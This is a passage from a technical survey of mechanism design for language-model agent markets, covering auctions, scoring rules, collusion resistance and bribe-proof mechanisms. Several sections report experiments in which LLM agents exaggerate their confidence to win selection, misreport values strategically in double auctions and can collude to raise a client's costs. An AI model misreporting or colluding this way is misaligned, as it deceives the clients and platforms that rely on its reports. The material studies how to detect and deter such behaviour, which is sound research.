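Guo also gives a procedure, Algorithm 4, for building such a mechanism. It is meant for a market in which agents have different competences at a list of tasks. Let $V_j$ be the value of task $j$ to the client and $q_{ij}$ agent $i$'s competence at it, a number between 0 and 1. The procedure takes the agents in turn and offers each one the task with the highest $V_j q_{ij}$. If $q_{(2)j}$ is the competence of the strongest competitor, the price is

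$$p_j = V_j\,\frac{q_{(2)j}}{q_{ij}}.$$

An agent that accepts an offer gets $V_j q_{ij} - p_j$, and the procedure deducts the price from its budget. The agent gets further offers as long as it has budget left and there are tasks to assign. Guo calls this mechanism a millipede game for agents with two steps of lookahead. However, Pycia and Troyan's characterisation by millipede games covers only settings without payments, so it does not apply to a mechanism that charges prices.

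Guo claims that accepting never leads to a loss "by construction". Substituting the price shows that this is true only if

$$q_{ij}^2 \ge q_{(2)j}.$$

Suppose a task is worth 100, the most competent agent has competence 0.8 and its strongest competitor has competence 0.7. The task is worth 80 to the most competent agent, but the price is $100 \times 0.7/0.8 = 87.5$, so it would lose 7.5 by accepting.

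Accepting a profitable offer may not be obviously best, because a later offer can be better. Suppose an agent has a budget of 80, and the procedure checks only that some budget is left before making an offer, so the agent can overspend on its last purchase.

| Task | Value to client | Agent's competence | Competitor's competence | Worth to agent | Price | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 90 | 88.9 | 1.1 |
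| 2 | 80 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 72 | 44.4 | 27.6 |

The agent is offered task 1 first. If it accepts, it uses up its budget and gains 1.1. If it could refuse and move on to task 2, it would gain 27.6. Guo infers that accepting beats every later offer because the agent gains at least 0 by accepting, but that would follow only if no later offer could bring more. In a personal-clock auction, the tentative deal gets steadily worse, which makes an agent's choice easy. Here the offers come in order of $V_j q_{ij}$, and the agent's profit can rise from one offer to the next.

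The procedure's checks do not resolve this problem. One line requires the best result of accepting to be at least as good as the worst result of refusing, which reverses the correct test, so almost any offer passes. A later line states the inequality correctly and would reject the example above, but the procedure does not say what to offer instead. As written, it also leaves a refused task on the agent's list, so the agent would get the same offer again and never reach task 2.

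A more basic problem is that the prices depend on the agents' competences, which are private information. If the client already knows them, it can assign the tasks directly, but if it has to ask, an agent can lower its own price by exaggerating. The agent with a competence of 0.8 pays 87.5 if it reports honestly. If it claims a competence of 1, it pays 70 and gains 10. In VCG and in a clock auction, an agent's own report never sets the price it pays.

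For a single task, a rising-price clock avoids these problems without using competences. Suppose the client will pay 100 only if the task succeeds, and competence is the probability of success. The right to do the task is worth 80 to the stronger agent and 70 to its competitor. The price rises until the competitor leaves at 70, and the stronger agent wins with an expected gain of 10. An agent that can replan needs only one step of lookahead to bid truthfully. With several tasks and a limited budget, though, an agent must decide which clock to stay in, and a better deal might again come later.

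## How language-model agents report in tests

Guo's bound takes a model's error rate as given. Experimenters can measure truthfulness more directly by writing a private value into an agent's prompt and comparing it with what the agent reports.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, studied agents that communicate through two common standards. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find one another, delegate tasks and negotiate. Neither standard gives agents a reason to be honest, so Albayaydh and Zhao added rules for a sealed-bid VCG auction. With one item for sale, the VCG price is the second-highest bid.

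Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 auctions with each of two Meta models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. Three agents valued the item at 40, 65 and 90, so the third should win and pay 65. The agent with the highest value won every time. Its bid was 90 in all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout, but with Llama 3.1 8B it ranged from 75 to 100 and matched the true value only once. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that truthfulness depends on the model as well as the mechanism.

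The false bids made little difference, though. If the other agents were honest, any bid above 65 won the item for 65. Llama 3.1 8B's winning bids averaged 0.93 below its value, with a standard deviation of 5.43, and a difference that small over 30 auctions could easily be chance. The paper defines a violation as a false report that changes the outcome in the agent's favour, which is impossible in a second-price auction, so both models had a violation rate of zero by that definition. The published figures count exact matches instead, so bids of 89 and 75 both fail. A model that misreports almost 10% of the time could still make 30 truthful bids in a row.

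Albayaydh and Zhao warn that a firm could change how truthfully its agent bids by replacing the model behind it, without anyone noticing. They suggest that their software for checking messages would catch this. In the auction, the software can check that an agent has not altered its bid and that the auctioneer has set the right price, but it has no access to the agent's value, so it cannot verify that the bid is truthful.

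### Exaggerating confidence to win work

A lone bidder cannot gain by lying in that auction. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a setting where an agent can. Six agents each find documents for a web query and report how confident they are that their contribution is relevant. A coordinator uses the two contributions with the highest reported confidence.

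Let $q_i$ be agent $i$'s true belief that its contribution is relevant and $r_i$ its report. A *proper scoring rule* pays an agent according to its report and the outcome, in such a way that an honest report earns the most on average. Zhou and colleagues use a version of the Brier score,

$$S(r_i, y_i) = 1 - (r_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the contribution is relevant and 0 if not. A false report lowers the expected score by $(r_i - q_i)^2$, so a small lie costs very little. But a small lie can be enough to get the agent selected. If the score has weight $\eta$, exaggerating by $d$ pays whenever selection is worth more than $\eta d^2$. With $\eta = 1$, an agent that needs to exaggerate by 0.1 will do so for any benefit above 0.01.

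The paper's audited scoring rule removes this incentive. If the coordinator chooses allocation $a$, agent $i$ receives

$$T_i = -G_i(a) - p_i + \frac{z_i}{\alpha_i}\big[x_i(a)\,y_i + \eta\, S(r_i, y_i)\big].$$

- $G_i(a)$ is the benefit the agent gets from being selected, such as exposure. The rule takes it back.
- $p_i$ is the Clarke payment, as in VCG, with reported confidence taking the place of reported value.
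- $x_i(a)\,y_i$ rewards a selected agent whose contribution proves relevant. The weight $x_i(a)$ depends on the agent's position and is zero if the coordinator does not select it.
- $z_i$ is 1 if the platform audits the contribution and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_i$ is the probability of an audit.

Dividing the reward by the audit probability $\alpha_i$ makes up for the missing audits. If the platform audits 30% of contributions, a reward of 0.9 becomes a payment of 3 after an audit and nothing otherwise, so the average payment is still 0.9. The agent has to be indifferent to this risk. When the platform audits 10% of contributions, the variance of payments in the web task is about 15 times as high as with full auditing.

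The agent still enjoys the benefit $G_i(a)$ itself, so the two cancel. Its expected utility is then

$$x_i(a)\,q_i + \sum_{j \ne i} x_j(a)\,r_j - H_i + \eta\big[1 - q_i(1-q_i) - (r_i-q_i)^2\big],$$

where $H_i$ is the best total the others could have had without agent $i$. As in VCG, an honest report leads the coordinator to maximise the first two terms, and the agent cannot affect $H_i$. The score makes honesty strictly best, because even a lie that leaves the selection unchanged lowers it.

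For example, suppose there is one place, with weight 1, and selection is worth 0.5. An agent with a belief of 0.6 faces a rival that reports 0.7. If the platform pays only the Brier score, the agent can report 0.71 and gain $0.5 - 0.11^2$, or about 0.49. Under the audited rule, the same report means it gives up the 0.5, earns 0.6 on average for relevance, pays 0.7 for displacing its rival and loses about 0.01 in score, so lying leaves it about 0.11 worse off.

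Zhou and colleagues tested how models respond to these incentives using six agents, two each running Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 200 queries. They fixed each agent's documents and initial confidence, then asked for its confidence again under three conditions. The neutral condition offered no reward, the selection-only condition rewarded being selected, and the scored condition added a Brier score to that reward. Each condition produced 1,200 reports.

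| Condition | Average change from neutral | Average distance from initial confidence | Agents below the cutoff that moved above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.185 | 0% |
| Selection only | +0.218 | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Scored | +0.070 | 0.225 | 51.6% |

Reports moved by 0.185 on average even in the neutral condition, which offered no reward. Without that condition, much of this ordinary variation would have looked like exaggeration. Scoring removed about two-thirds of the upward shift, but half of the agents below the cutoff still exaggerated enough to cross it.

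The scored condition did not use the audited rule, which Zhou and colleagues tested only on models that had a tool listing the expected payoff of every permitted report without marking the best one. Under this rule, reports differed from initial confidence by 0.014 on average, and 0.8% of the agents below the cutoff crossed it. A simpler rule, which takes back the benefit of selection and pays the Brier score but has no Clarke payment or reward for relevance, did about as well, at 0.007 and 2.1%. With the Brier score alone, the figures were 0.325 and 75.3%, so most of the improvement came from taking back the benefit.

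The extra terms help when agents calculate imprecisely, because they make agents lose more payoff if they change the selection by lying. In simulations where an optimiser chose the reports, the terms raised this average loss from 0.335 to 0.646. Agents can still misreport substantially while losing little payoff. With $\eta = 1$, an agent within 0.01 of its best payoff can give a report up to 0.1 away from the truth.

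The platform also has to know what selection is worth to each agent. If it underestimates the benefit even slightly, an agent close enough to the cutoff gains by lying. This would be a serious problem when selection benefits agents outside the platform, for instance by winning them future customers.

### Sealed bids and rising prices

In theory, bidders can see more easily that honesty is their best strategy in a rising-price auction than in a sealed second-price auction. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested whether this helps language models. Three bidders drew whole-dollar values between 0 and 49. In one version they submitted sealed bids, and in the other they chose at each price whether to stay or leave, without learning when their rivals left. The table shows the average difference between bid and value.

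| Model | Sealed bid | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −\$0.50 | −\$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −\$1.60 | −\$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −\$3.30 | −\$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −\$5.30 | −\$0.30 |

All four models bid too low in the sealed auction, whereas people usually bid too high. Gemma's average error was about a fifth of the average value. Every model bid closer to its true value in the rising-price auction, though Gemini improved only a little. The largest errors, of \$10 to \$20, also mostly disappeared, so the better averages were not just the result of errors cancelling out. A rising-price auction ends before the winner reveals how high it would have gone, so it can hide overbidding by the winner.

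Obvious strategy-proofness may not fully explain the improvement. Zhang discusses a treatment in which people submit sealed bids and then watch a clock determine the result. The clock doesn't change the available choices, so the auction is still not obviously strategy-proof. Yet it removes about half of the difference in errors between the sealed auction and a rising-price auction in which bidders see their rivals leave. Zhang attributes this to the clock prompting people to compare each price with the next.

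Language models show a similar effect. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that describing a sealed second-price auction as a clock made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku bid more truthfully, but did not help Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already bidding close to its value. A designer who cannot change an auction's rules may therefore get some of the benefit by describing them differently.

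Other changes to the prompt had mixed effects. Zhu and colleagues found that laying out the possible payoffs roughly halved departures from truthful play. In their test of a school-matching procedure where students do best by ranking schools truthfully, explaining why truthful ranking was safe cut the average error in the rankings from 4.2% to 0.2%. But prompts to plan through later rounds or think about rivals' beliefs made play worse overall.

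When the payoff and safety prompts improved bidding, the models' short written plans showed no matching improvement in strategic understanding. Other prompts changed the plans without improving the bids. An agent's description of its strategy is therefore a poor substitute for checking its reports.

Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose models that still made mistakes. Shah and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini, which spends extra computation on reasoning, and it bid almost exactly as theory predicts in the private-value auctions where it gave usable bids. It gave none in the clock auctions, so there is no direct comparison for that model. Otherwise, their experiments, which included over 1,000 auctions with GPT-4o, also showed that clocks reduce errors wherever there is enough data. But Zhu, Shah and Parkes worked on both papers, so the results don't confirm each other independently. The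 evidence that simpler rules make language models more truthful comes mainly from older and weaker models, and stronger ones may have little room to improve in auctions this simple.

### How many moves ahead do models plan?

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) estimates lookahead in a two-player board game from the moves that models consider in their written reasoning. The average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies (single moves by either player) across models, with a mean of 1.78. The models searched less deeply than people did, and the models that played better did so mainly by considering more first moves.

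Since bounded lookahead counts only an agent's own later moves, a search of $d$ plies corresponds to

$$k = \lceil d/2 \rceil - 1.$$

One or two plies give $k = 0$, and three or four give $k = 1$. By this measure, a typical model in the study planned only its current move, while the model that searched deepest usually planned one more. That would be enough for a rising-price auction if the agent can replan at each price. But results from a board game may not carry over to auctions, and a model may consider moves that it does not write down.

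Some published figures for planning depth are far larger because they measure something other than lookahead. In *Can LLMs Play Ô Ăn Quan Game?* (2025), a test with a traditional Vietnamese board game, Llama 3.3 70B reached a "planning depth" of over 250 on some moves, but this was the number of steps the model generated for each move. A model can write hundreds of steps about one position without considering what happens after its next move.

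### Violation rates from 500 games

An earlier, less direct test by Guo used 500 game instances from GTBench, a benchmark of strategic games. The violation rates come from games that require at most two steps of lookahead, and the models are now several generations old.

| Model | Violation rate | 95% interval | Errors within two steps | Prompt reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.127 | 0.103–0.152 | 0.112 | 0.015 |
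| GPT-4 | 0.157 | 0.131–0.184 | 0.138 | 0.019 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.207 | 0.178–0.238 | 0.176 | 0.031 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.220 | 0.191–0.251 | 0.193 | 0.027 |

These rates measure how often models depart from the best strategy in a game, not how often they misreport to a mechanism. For example, the best strategy in poker includes bluffing, so a perfect player would regularly deceive its opponents and still have a violation rate of zero. A model could also play board games badly but report its costs honestly.

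Guo later restates each measured rate as an upper bound, for example $\varepsilon \le 0.157$ for GPT-4, although that model's interval extends to 0.184. The prompt reversals of two models exceed the theorem's bound of 0.025, but only by the equivalent of about three games in 500 for Llama-3-70B and about one in 500 for Mixtral-8x22B.

### Mistake, instruction or strategy

An agent may misreport because it has miscalculated, because it was prompted to, or because it has worked out that lying raises its payoff. A designer needs to know which, because the remedies differ. Simpler rules can reduce mistakes but will not stop an agent from following an instruction to lie. If lying raises the agent's payoff, the designer has to change the payoffs.

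A bidder acting alone can never gain from a false bid in a single round of a second-price auction, so the auction is useful for finding mistakes but cannot show whether an agent would lie for profit. Both an honest agent and a purely self-interested one would submit the same 30 truthful bids as Llama 4 Scout.

An experiment can detect strategic reporting only if its mechanism rewards lying. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) uses a double auction with three buyers and three sellers. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. Each pair trades at the midpoint of the two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. A buyer with a value of 100 who faces an asking price of 60 pays 80 if it bids honestly, but only 65 if it bids 70.

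Erdogan and colleagues ran 30 such markets with each of ten recent models, telling the agents to maximise their own gains. When agents learned everyone's exact values and costs instead of just their order, sellers asked for more in all ten models and buyers bid less in nine. Random mistakes would not favour the agents so consistently, which suggests that they misreported strategically. The strategy often backfired, though, because buyers and sellers misjudged how much they could demand and missed profitable trades. With Claude Opus 5.5, the gains from trade fell from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1%.

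An instruction to maximise gains could also lead an agent to bargain hard without working out whether doing so increases its gains. An experiment can separate these possibilities by changing the instruction and the payment rule independently. Suppose a task costs an agent 2. The client pays either what the agent asks or a VCG fee that the agent's report cannot affect. One version of the prompt states the payoffs without advice, and the other also tells the agent to ask for more than its cost. An agent driven by only one of the three causes would behave as follows.

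| Payment rule and prompt | Makes mistakes | Follows instructions | Acts strategically |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG fee, no advice | Misses 2 by some amount | Reports 2 | Reports 2 |
| VCG fee, told to ask for more | Misses 2 by a similar amount | Reports more than 2 | Reports 2 |
| Own asking price, no advice | Misses 2 by a similar amount | Reports 2 | Reports more than 2 |
| Own asking price, told to ask for more | Misses 2 by a similar amount | Reports more than 2 | Reports more than 2 |

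Some payment rules are harder to understand than others, so agents may make more mistakes under some rules. Zhou and colleagues partly avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the rewards. They also tested agents with a tool that showed them the payoffs. If agents exaggerated only because they could not calculate the payoffs, the tool should have made them more honest under every rule. Under the Brier score alone, where lying can raise an agent's payoff, reports were further from initial confidence with the tool than without it. Under the audited rule, where lying never raises the payoff, reports with the tool were almost exactly truthful. This pattern suggests that agents exaggerated strategically, although the tool condition also showed them their rivals' reports, which may have contributed. Even with the tool, only 78% of reports under the Brier score maximised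 the agent's payoff, so some mistakes remained.

A model's *task-completion horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, does not determine how strategically it will report. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. A model might finish a day of programming by writing some code, running the tests and fixing whatever fails. It can do this with very little lookahead, and the tests do not change in response to its behaviour. Refusing a price of 6 today to get a price of 3 tomorrow takes almost no time and one further step of planning, but the agent has to anticipate how the seller will use its answer.

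An agent that searches only a few moves ahead in a board game may still find profitable lies in a mechanism. If it can work on a program for hours, it could simulate the mechanism and test false reports on it.

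## Joint misreporting and the mechanisms that resist it

In the sale of two tasks, agents A, B, C and D have costs of 2, 3, 5 and 9. If all four report honestly, A and B do the work for 5 each. Suppose C reports 9 instead of 5. A and B still get the tasks, but the fee for each rises to 9, so the client pays 18 instead of 10. B gains an extra 4. C gets no task either way, so it loses nothing by lying, and B can pay it 1 to do so and keep the other 3. A also gains an extra 4, although it took no part in the deal.

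VCG's guarantee still holds here, since neither B nor C can gain by changing its report alone.

### What counts as resistance

Definitions of coalition resistance differ in which joint misreports they rule out. A mechanism is *weakly group strategy-proof* if no coalition can misreport so that every member strictly gains. It is *strongly group strategy-proof* if no coalition can misreport so that one member gains and no member loses. In the task sale, B gains 4 and C breaks even when they misreport together, so the sale passes the weak test against this coalition but fails the strong one.

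Both definitions assume that members cannot pay each other. If they can, only the coalition's total matters, because members can divide it as they like. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of economic infrastructure for AI agents, use a version with two limits, one on the coalition's size and one on its gain. Let $\sigma^*$ be the intended behaviour and $\sigma_S$ any joint strategy of a coalition $S$. A mechanism is $(\tau, G)$-collusion-resistant if, for every coalition of at most $\tau$ agents,

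$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \in S} u_i(\sigma_S, \sigma^*_{-S})\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \in S} u_i(\sigma^*)\Big] \le G.$$

(The survey writes $B$ for the gain limit, which would clash with agent B here.)

Suppose the client refuses to pay more than 12 per task. With the four costs above, coalitions could gain the following amounts.

| Largest coalition | Most it can gain | How |
|---|---|---|
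| 1 | 0 | |
| 2 | 4 | C reports 9 and shares the gain with A or B |
| 3 | 8 | C reports 9 and shares the gain with A and B |
| 4 | 14 | C and D both report 12 |

Without the ceiling, C and D could push the fee as high as they liked. A guarantee must also hold for costs the client has not seen. If A, B and C all had a cost of 0 and D had a cost of 12, C's lie would raise B's fee from 0 to 12, so $G$ would have to be at least 12 for pairs.

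Sun and colleagues find that even the classical mechanisms with the best guarantees in their survey reach only $\tau = 1$ and $G = 0$, which covers a single participant, even one using several identities, but not two participants acting together. Current agent markets offer weaker guarantees. For example, signatures control who can authorise a payment but do not limit what a coalition can gain.

### Why a simple mechanism stops some coalitions

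Li proves that every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is weakly group strategy-proof, meaning that no coalition can depart from honest play in a way that makes every member strictly better off. In any coalition that departs, some member must do so first. Because the mechanism is obviously strategy-proof, the best outcome that member could get by departing at that point is no better than the worst it could get by staying honest, whatever the other members do later. That member therefore cannot strictly gain.

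Arribillaga, Masso and Neme (2025) show that a mechanism is obviously strategy-proof for groups exactly when it is obviously strategy-proof for individuals. Li's result follows from this equivalence.

The falling-price clock passes, so no coalition can use it to make all its members strictly better off without side payments. But B and C can still manipulate it if B pays C afterward. C leaves at the opening price of 10, D leaves at 9, and the clock stops with A and B remaining at 9 each. C is the first to deviate and breaks even before B's payment, which is consistent with the proof. Li rules this out by assuming that agents have no dealings with each other after the mechanism ends, and notes that such dealings often leave agents without a dominant strategy.

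Switching from sealed reports to a clock doesn't make this sale more resistant to coalitions. Any false costs a coalition reports in the sealed version would produce the same result if its members acted on them in the clock. The sealed version is therefore also weakly group strategy-proof, even though it isn't obviously strategy-proof.

Other VCG mechanisms fail even the weak test. Suppose a client is selling two hours on a server. Agents 1 and 2 each want one hour and value it at 4, while agent 3 wants both hours and values them at 10 in total. If everyone is honest, agent 3 wins. If agents 1 and 2 both report 10, they win, and each pays nothing because the other's report alone equals agent 3's. Each gains 4 with no side payment. By Li's result, no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can use this rule with these payments, whatever order the designer asks the questions in.

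### Making some member pay for the lie

B and C succeed because C loses nothing by lying. Hagen (2023), in *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement*, works out what a buyer can do about this when suppliers cannot pay each other. The buyer can set a price in advance for each possible number of suppliers, with higher prices for larger numbers. It offers the highest price first. Suppliers who refuse leave, and the price drops to the one set for the number remaining.

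Suppose the client offers each agent 8 if four take part, 6 if three do, 4 if two do and 3 if only one does. D refuses 8 because its task costs it 9. The other three accept 6, and the client buys three tasks for 18. C can no longer help B by leaving, because that would lower the price to 4. The group can raise the price only if D stays in, and D would then lose 1. The mechanism is therefore strongly group strategy-proof.

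The client gives up control over how many tasks it buys. In this example it wanted two and got three, and it would get none if every agent's cost were high enough. Hagen proves that any strongly group strategy-proof mechanism that suppliers enter willingly carries this risk of buying nothing.

Such a mechanism also cannot always give the work to the cheapest suppliers. The proof uses the fact that a joint misreport that leaves everyone's work the same must also leave everyone's payment the same. With one task and two agents, A and B, this means A receives one fixed amount when it works and another when it doesn't, so it prefers to work whenever its cost is below the difference between them. Always giving the task to the cheaper agent would require A to work whenever its cost is below B's, which is impossible because the difference is fixed and B's cost varies.

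Hagen also finds that a single price serves the buyer at least as well as the list of prices if the suppliers' costs are independent and follow the same distribution, and every unit is worth the same to the buyer. A list can help when the buyer expects some suppliers to be cheaper than others.

Side payments also defeat the list. In the example, A could pay D 1.5 to stay in. A would gain 2 from the higher price and keep 0.5 after the payment, while D would lose 1 on the task but end up 0.5 ahead.

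### What side payments rule out

If agents can collude with side payments, no strategy-proof mechanism always chooses the outcome with the highest total value, a result that Hagen credits to early work including Green and Laffont's of 1979. The task sale shows why changing the VCG payments does not help. With unrestricted valuations, the only candidates are Groves mechanisms, in which A pays

$$p_A = h_A - (\text{the others' reported total at the chosen outcome}),$$

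where $h_A$ depends only on the other agents' reports. Suppose C's report changes but the same agents work. C's own payment stays the same, because otherwise C could gain by lying alone. A's payment must stay the same too. If it didn't, A could pay C to send the report that suits A, at no cost to C.

Now let C's report rise from 5 to 8.

- If A's cost is 2, A and B work in both cases. The others' total stays at −3, so $h_A$ must not change.
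- If A's cost is 20, B and C work in both cases. The others' total falls from −8 to −11, so $h_A$ must fall by 3.

Since $h_A$ cannot depend on A's report, it cannot satisfy both conditions. Every Groves mechanism therefore allows a bribe in at least one of these cases.

This argument needs only two agents, one of whom lies. In 2000, James Schummer gave this case a separate definition, calling a mechanism *bribe-proof* if no agent can pay another to misreport so that both are better off. *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains* (Mihalák, Penna and Widmayer, 2018) illustrates the problem with a second-price auction in which two bidders value an item at 10 and 9. If the first pays the second to bid 1, the first buys the item for 1 instead of 9.

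Requiring a strategy-proof mechanism to be bribe-proof as well rules out almost everything. Suppose C's cost could be anything from 5 to 8, and divide that range into $n$ equal steps. If C lies by one step, it loses at most $3/n$, and it loses anything only if the lie changes whether C works. In a strategy-proof mechanism, that happens at no more than one step, because an agent that raises its reported cost can only lose work. At each step, A's payoff can change by no more than C loses, since otherwise A could profit by bribing C to lie. Over the whole range, A's payoff therefore changes by at most $3/n$. Since $n$ can be as large as we like, A's payoff cannot depend on C's report.

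The client must therefore set each agent's terms without using the other agents' reports. Where agents' outcomes are independent, this leaves *posted prices*, which each agent can take or leave. Hagen lists Goldberg and Hartline's 2005 paper among several that arrive at posted prices or similarly rigid mechanisms. Where one agent's outcome constrains another's, even posted prices may not prevent joint misreporting, and Schummer showed that in sufficiently varied settings only a fixed outcome does.

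Two agents can jointly manipulate a posted price of 6 if the client insists on exactly two tasks. A, B and C all accept, so suppose the client uses a fixed order to choose C and A. C gains 1, while B would gain 3 if it had C's task. B can pay C 2 to refuse, which leaves both 1 better off. To prevent this, the client has to buy from everyone who accepts.

Hagen proves that if suppliers can also pass units to each other, the buyer must offer everyone the same price per unit. Otherwise, a supplier offered a higher price could take on extra units and pay a supplier offered a lower price to produce them.

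### Four ways to weaken the requirements

The argument for posted prices relies on dividing a lie into many small ones, which is impossible if costs can take only two values. Mihalák and colleagues use this to build bribe-proof mechanisms for agents whose cost is either low, $L$, or high, $H$. The client pays every worker $(L+H)/2$, plus a fixed amount to each agent if it wants them all to take part willingly. With costs of 2 and 6, the payment is 4, so a low-cost agent gains 2 by working and a high-cost agent loses 2. If one high-cost agent bribes another to take its place, the first avoids a loss of 2 and the second takes it on, so together they gain nothing. If a high-cost agent replaces a low-cost one, the two together lose 4, because the low-cost agent gives up its gain of 2 and the high-cost agent loses 2.

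This works for any problem in which each agent either works or doesn't and the client minimises total cost, as long as no agent can change who else works without changing whether it works itself. The main limitation is the number of possible costs each agent can have. When a client buys a fixed number of items from the cheapest sellers, a similar mechanism can handle three possible costs by paying everyone the middle one, but no bribe-proof mechanism can handle four. When a client buys a route through a network whose links belong to different agents, bribe-proof mechanisms can handle at most two possible costs, and no mechanism resists coalitions of three or more agents.

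The client can also ask agents whom they are colluding with. Hagen notes that this can make VCG collusion-proof if each agent belongs to one fixed coalition. Suppose B and C declare themselves and the client treats them as a single participant. Without them, A and D would do the work for 11. A's cost in the chosen outcome is 2, so the client pays B and C the difference, a combined 9. They gain 6, as much as C's lie would have brought them, so they have no reason to hide their coalition. The client pays 14 in total, less than the 18 it would pay if they colluded secretly but more than the 10 it would pay if they competed.

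A designer could also settle for resistance with high probability. Suppose the client counts the agents that report a cost below 6, rounds the count down to a random grid and posts a price that depends only on the rounded number. It buys from everyone who accepts. The grid consists of the numbers $2^{j+U}$ for whole numbers $j$, and the client draws $U$ evenly between 0 and 1 once the reports are in. If $k$ agents outside the coalition are in the count, a coalition of $t$ agents can move the count only between $k$ and $k+t$. As long as $t \le k$, a grid point falls in that range with probability

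$$\log_2 \frac{k+t}{k}.$$

With $k = 97$ and $t = 3$, this probability is about 4.4%. The rest of the time, nothing the coalition reports can affect the price, and it does best by reporting honestly. With $k = 2$ and $t = 2$, the probability is 100%, so this method does not protect the client with four agents.

### Using a guess about who is colluding

The fourth way is to use outside information about the bidders, such as their past behaviour. *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) studies a seller with several identical items and bidders who each want one. A machine-learning classifier labels each bidder as a colluder or not, and may be wrong. The colluders act as one participant and can make side payments freely and pass items among themselves.

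In a VCG auction, such a coalition lowers the price by having some of its members bid zero. Kudva and colleagues show that this seriously reduces total value only if the coalition is large. If bidders' values are independent and follow the same distribution, the seller can make up the loss by recruiting one honest bidder for each colluder, so 2 colluders among 100 bidders require only 2 recruits. Even if the colluders win nothing, the auction then has as many honest bidders as it originally had bidders, and their values are equally good on average.

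That result is about total value, not what the auctioneer earns or pays. In the task sale, C's lie doesn't change who does the work, so total value stays the same, but the client pays 80% more. A coalition of two can therefore greatly increase a client's bill.

Posted prices have a different weakness when there are too few items. Suppose one item is for sale at 6, and two bidders value it at 10. If the seller chooses at random among those who accept, each has a 50% chance of getting it. If one bidder recruits three accomplices to accept on its behalf, its chance rises to 80% and the honest bidder's falls to 20%.

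Kudva and colleagues propose a mechanism that sets the price from the bids of bidders labelled honest and serves those bidders first. It goes through these bids from lowest to highest and decides after each one whether to stop. Once it has used a bid, it cannot set a price below that bid, so the bidder cannot win. Winners therefore cannot lower their own price. Bidders labelled as colluders can buy whatever is left at the same price, which their bids do not affect. If every label is right, all bidders, including the colluders, do best by bidding truthfully.

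If some labels are wrong, honest bidders still have no reason to lie, but a colluder labelled honest may influence the price. Kudva and colleagues find that missing a colluder does less damage than labelling an honest bidder a colluder, because the honest bidder then has to wait for leftovers. A seller should therefore label a bidder as a colluder only on fairly strong evidence.

The guarantee also assumes a single coalition. With two rival coalitions and few leftovers, each could improve its chances by having members accept on behalf of others, as in the ordinary posted-price sale.

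### Sharing goods without payments

When agents share goods without payments, fairness usually conflicts with truthfulness, so designers ask how much an agent can gain by lying. The *incentive ratio* is the largest factor by which lying can multiply the utility an agent would get from reporting honestly. *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) extends this ratio to coalitions of up to $c$ agents and compares three rules.

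- *Maximum Nash welfare* chooses the division that maximises the product of the agents' utilities.
- *Probabilistic serial* lets all agents consume their favourite remaining goods at the same speed.
- *Round-robin* lets agents take turns picking whole goods.

| Rule | Limit for one agent | Limit on a gain that every member exceeds | Limit on one member's gain when no member loses |
|---|---|---|---|
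| Maximum Nash welfare | 2 | 2 | $c+1$ |
| Probabilistic serial | 2 | $c+1$ | $c+1$ |
| Round-robin | 2 | $c+1$ | None for $c \ge 2$ |

The last two columns correspond to weak and strong group strategy-proofness, which would require a ratio of 1 for coalitions of every size. All three rules are equally resistant to a single misreporting agent. With a coalition of four, probabilistic serial and round-robin can let every member multiply its utility by 5, while under maximum Nash welfare at least one member can at most double its utility.

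Round-robin has no limit in the last column because a member can, like C in the task sale, help another enormously without losing anything. Suppose agent 1 picks first and values two goods equally, while agent 2 values the first good at 1 and the second at 0.001. If agent 1 takes the first good, agent 2 is left with 0.001. If agent 1 takes the second instead, it loses nothing and agent 2 gets 1,000 times as much.

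These ratios are worst cases, in which the liars know everyone else's preferences and can calculate their best joint lie. A large ratio may also represent only a small gain if the agent would otherwise get almost nothing.

### Agreeing on an answer

Agents can do even more by agreeing on what to report when a mechanism pays them for matching each other. *Peer prediction* mechanisms use such payments to collect opinions or observations that nobody can check. An agent that has seen something good expects others to have seen it too, so a designer can reward each report according to how well it predicts another agent's report.

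*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) uses the example of customers reviewing a plumber. A customer who got good work believes there is a 0.87 probability that another customer also got good work, while a customer who got bad work puts that probability at 0.39. The website pays for a review only if it matches another customer's, at \$1.54 for a good review and \$2.62 for a bad one. If the other customer is honest, a customer who got good work expects \$1.34 from telling the truth and \$0.34 from lying. A customer who got bad work expects \$1.60 from telling the truth and \$0.60 from lying.

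Since 75% of customers get good work, honest customers earn about \$1.40 on average. If they all agree to leave bad reviews, each earns \$2.62 every time. Every customer strictly gains, so the mechanism is not even weakly group strategy-proof. The agreement needs no side payments or enforcement, because a customer who breaks it by leaving a good review earns nothing.

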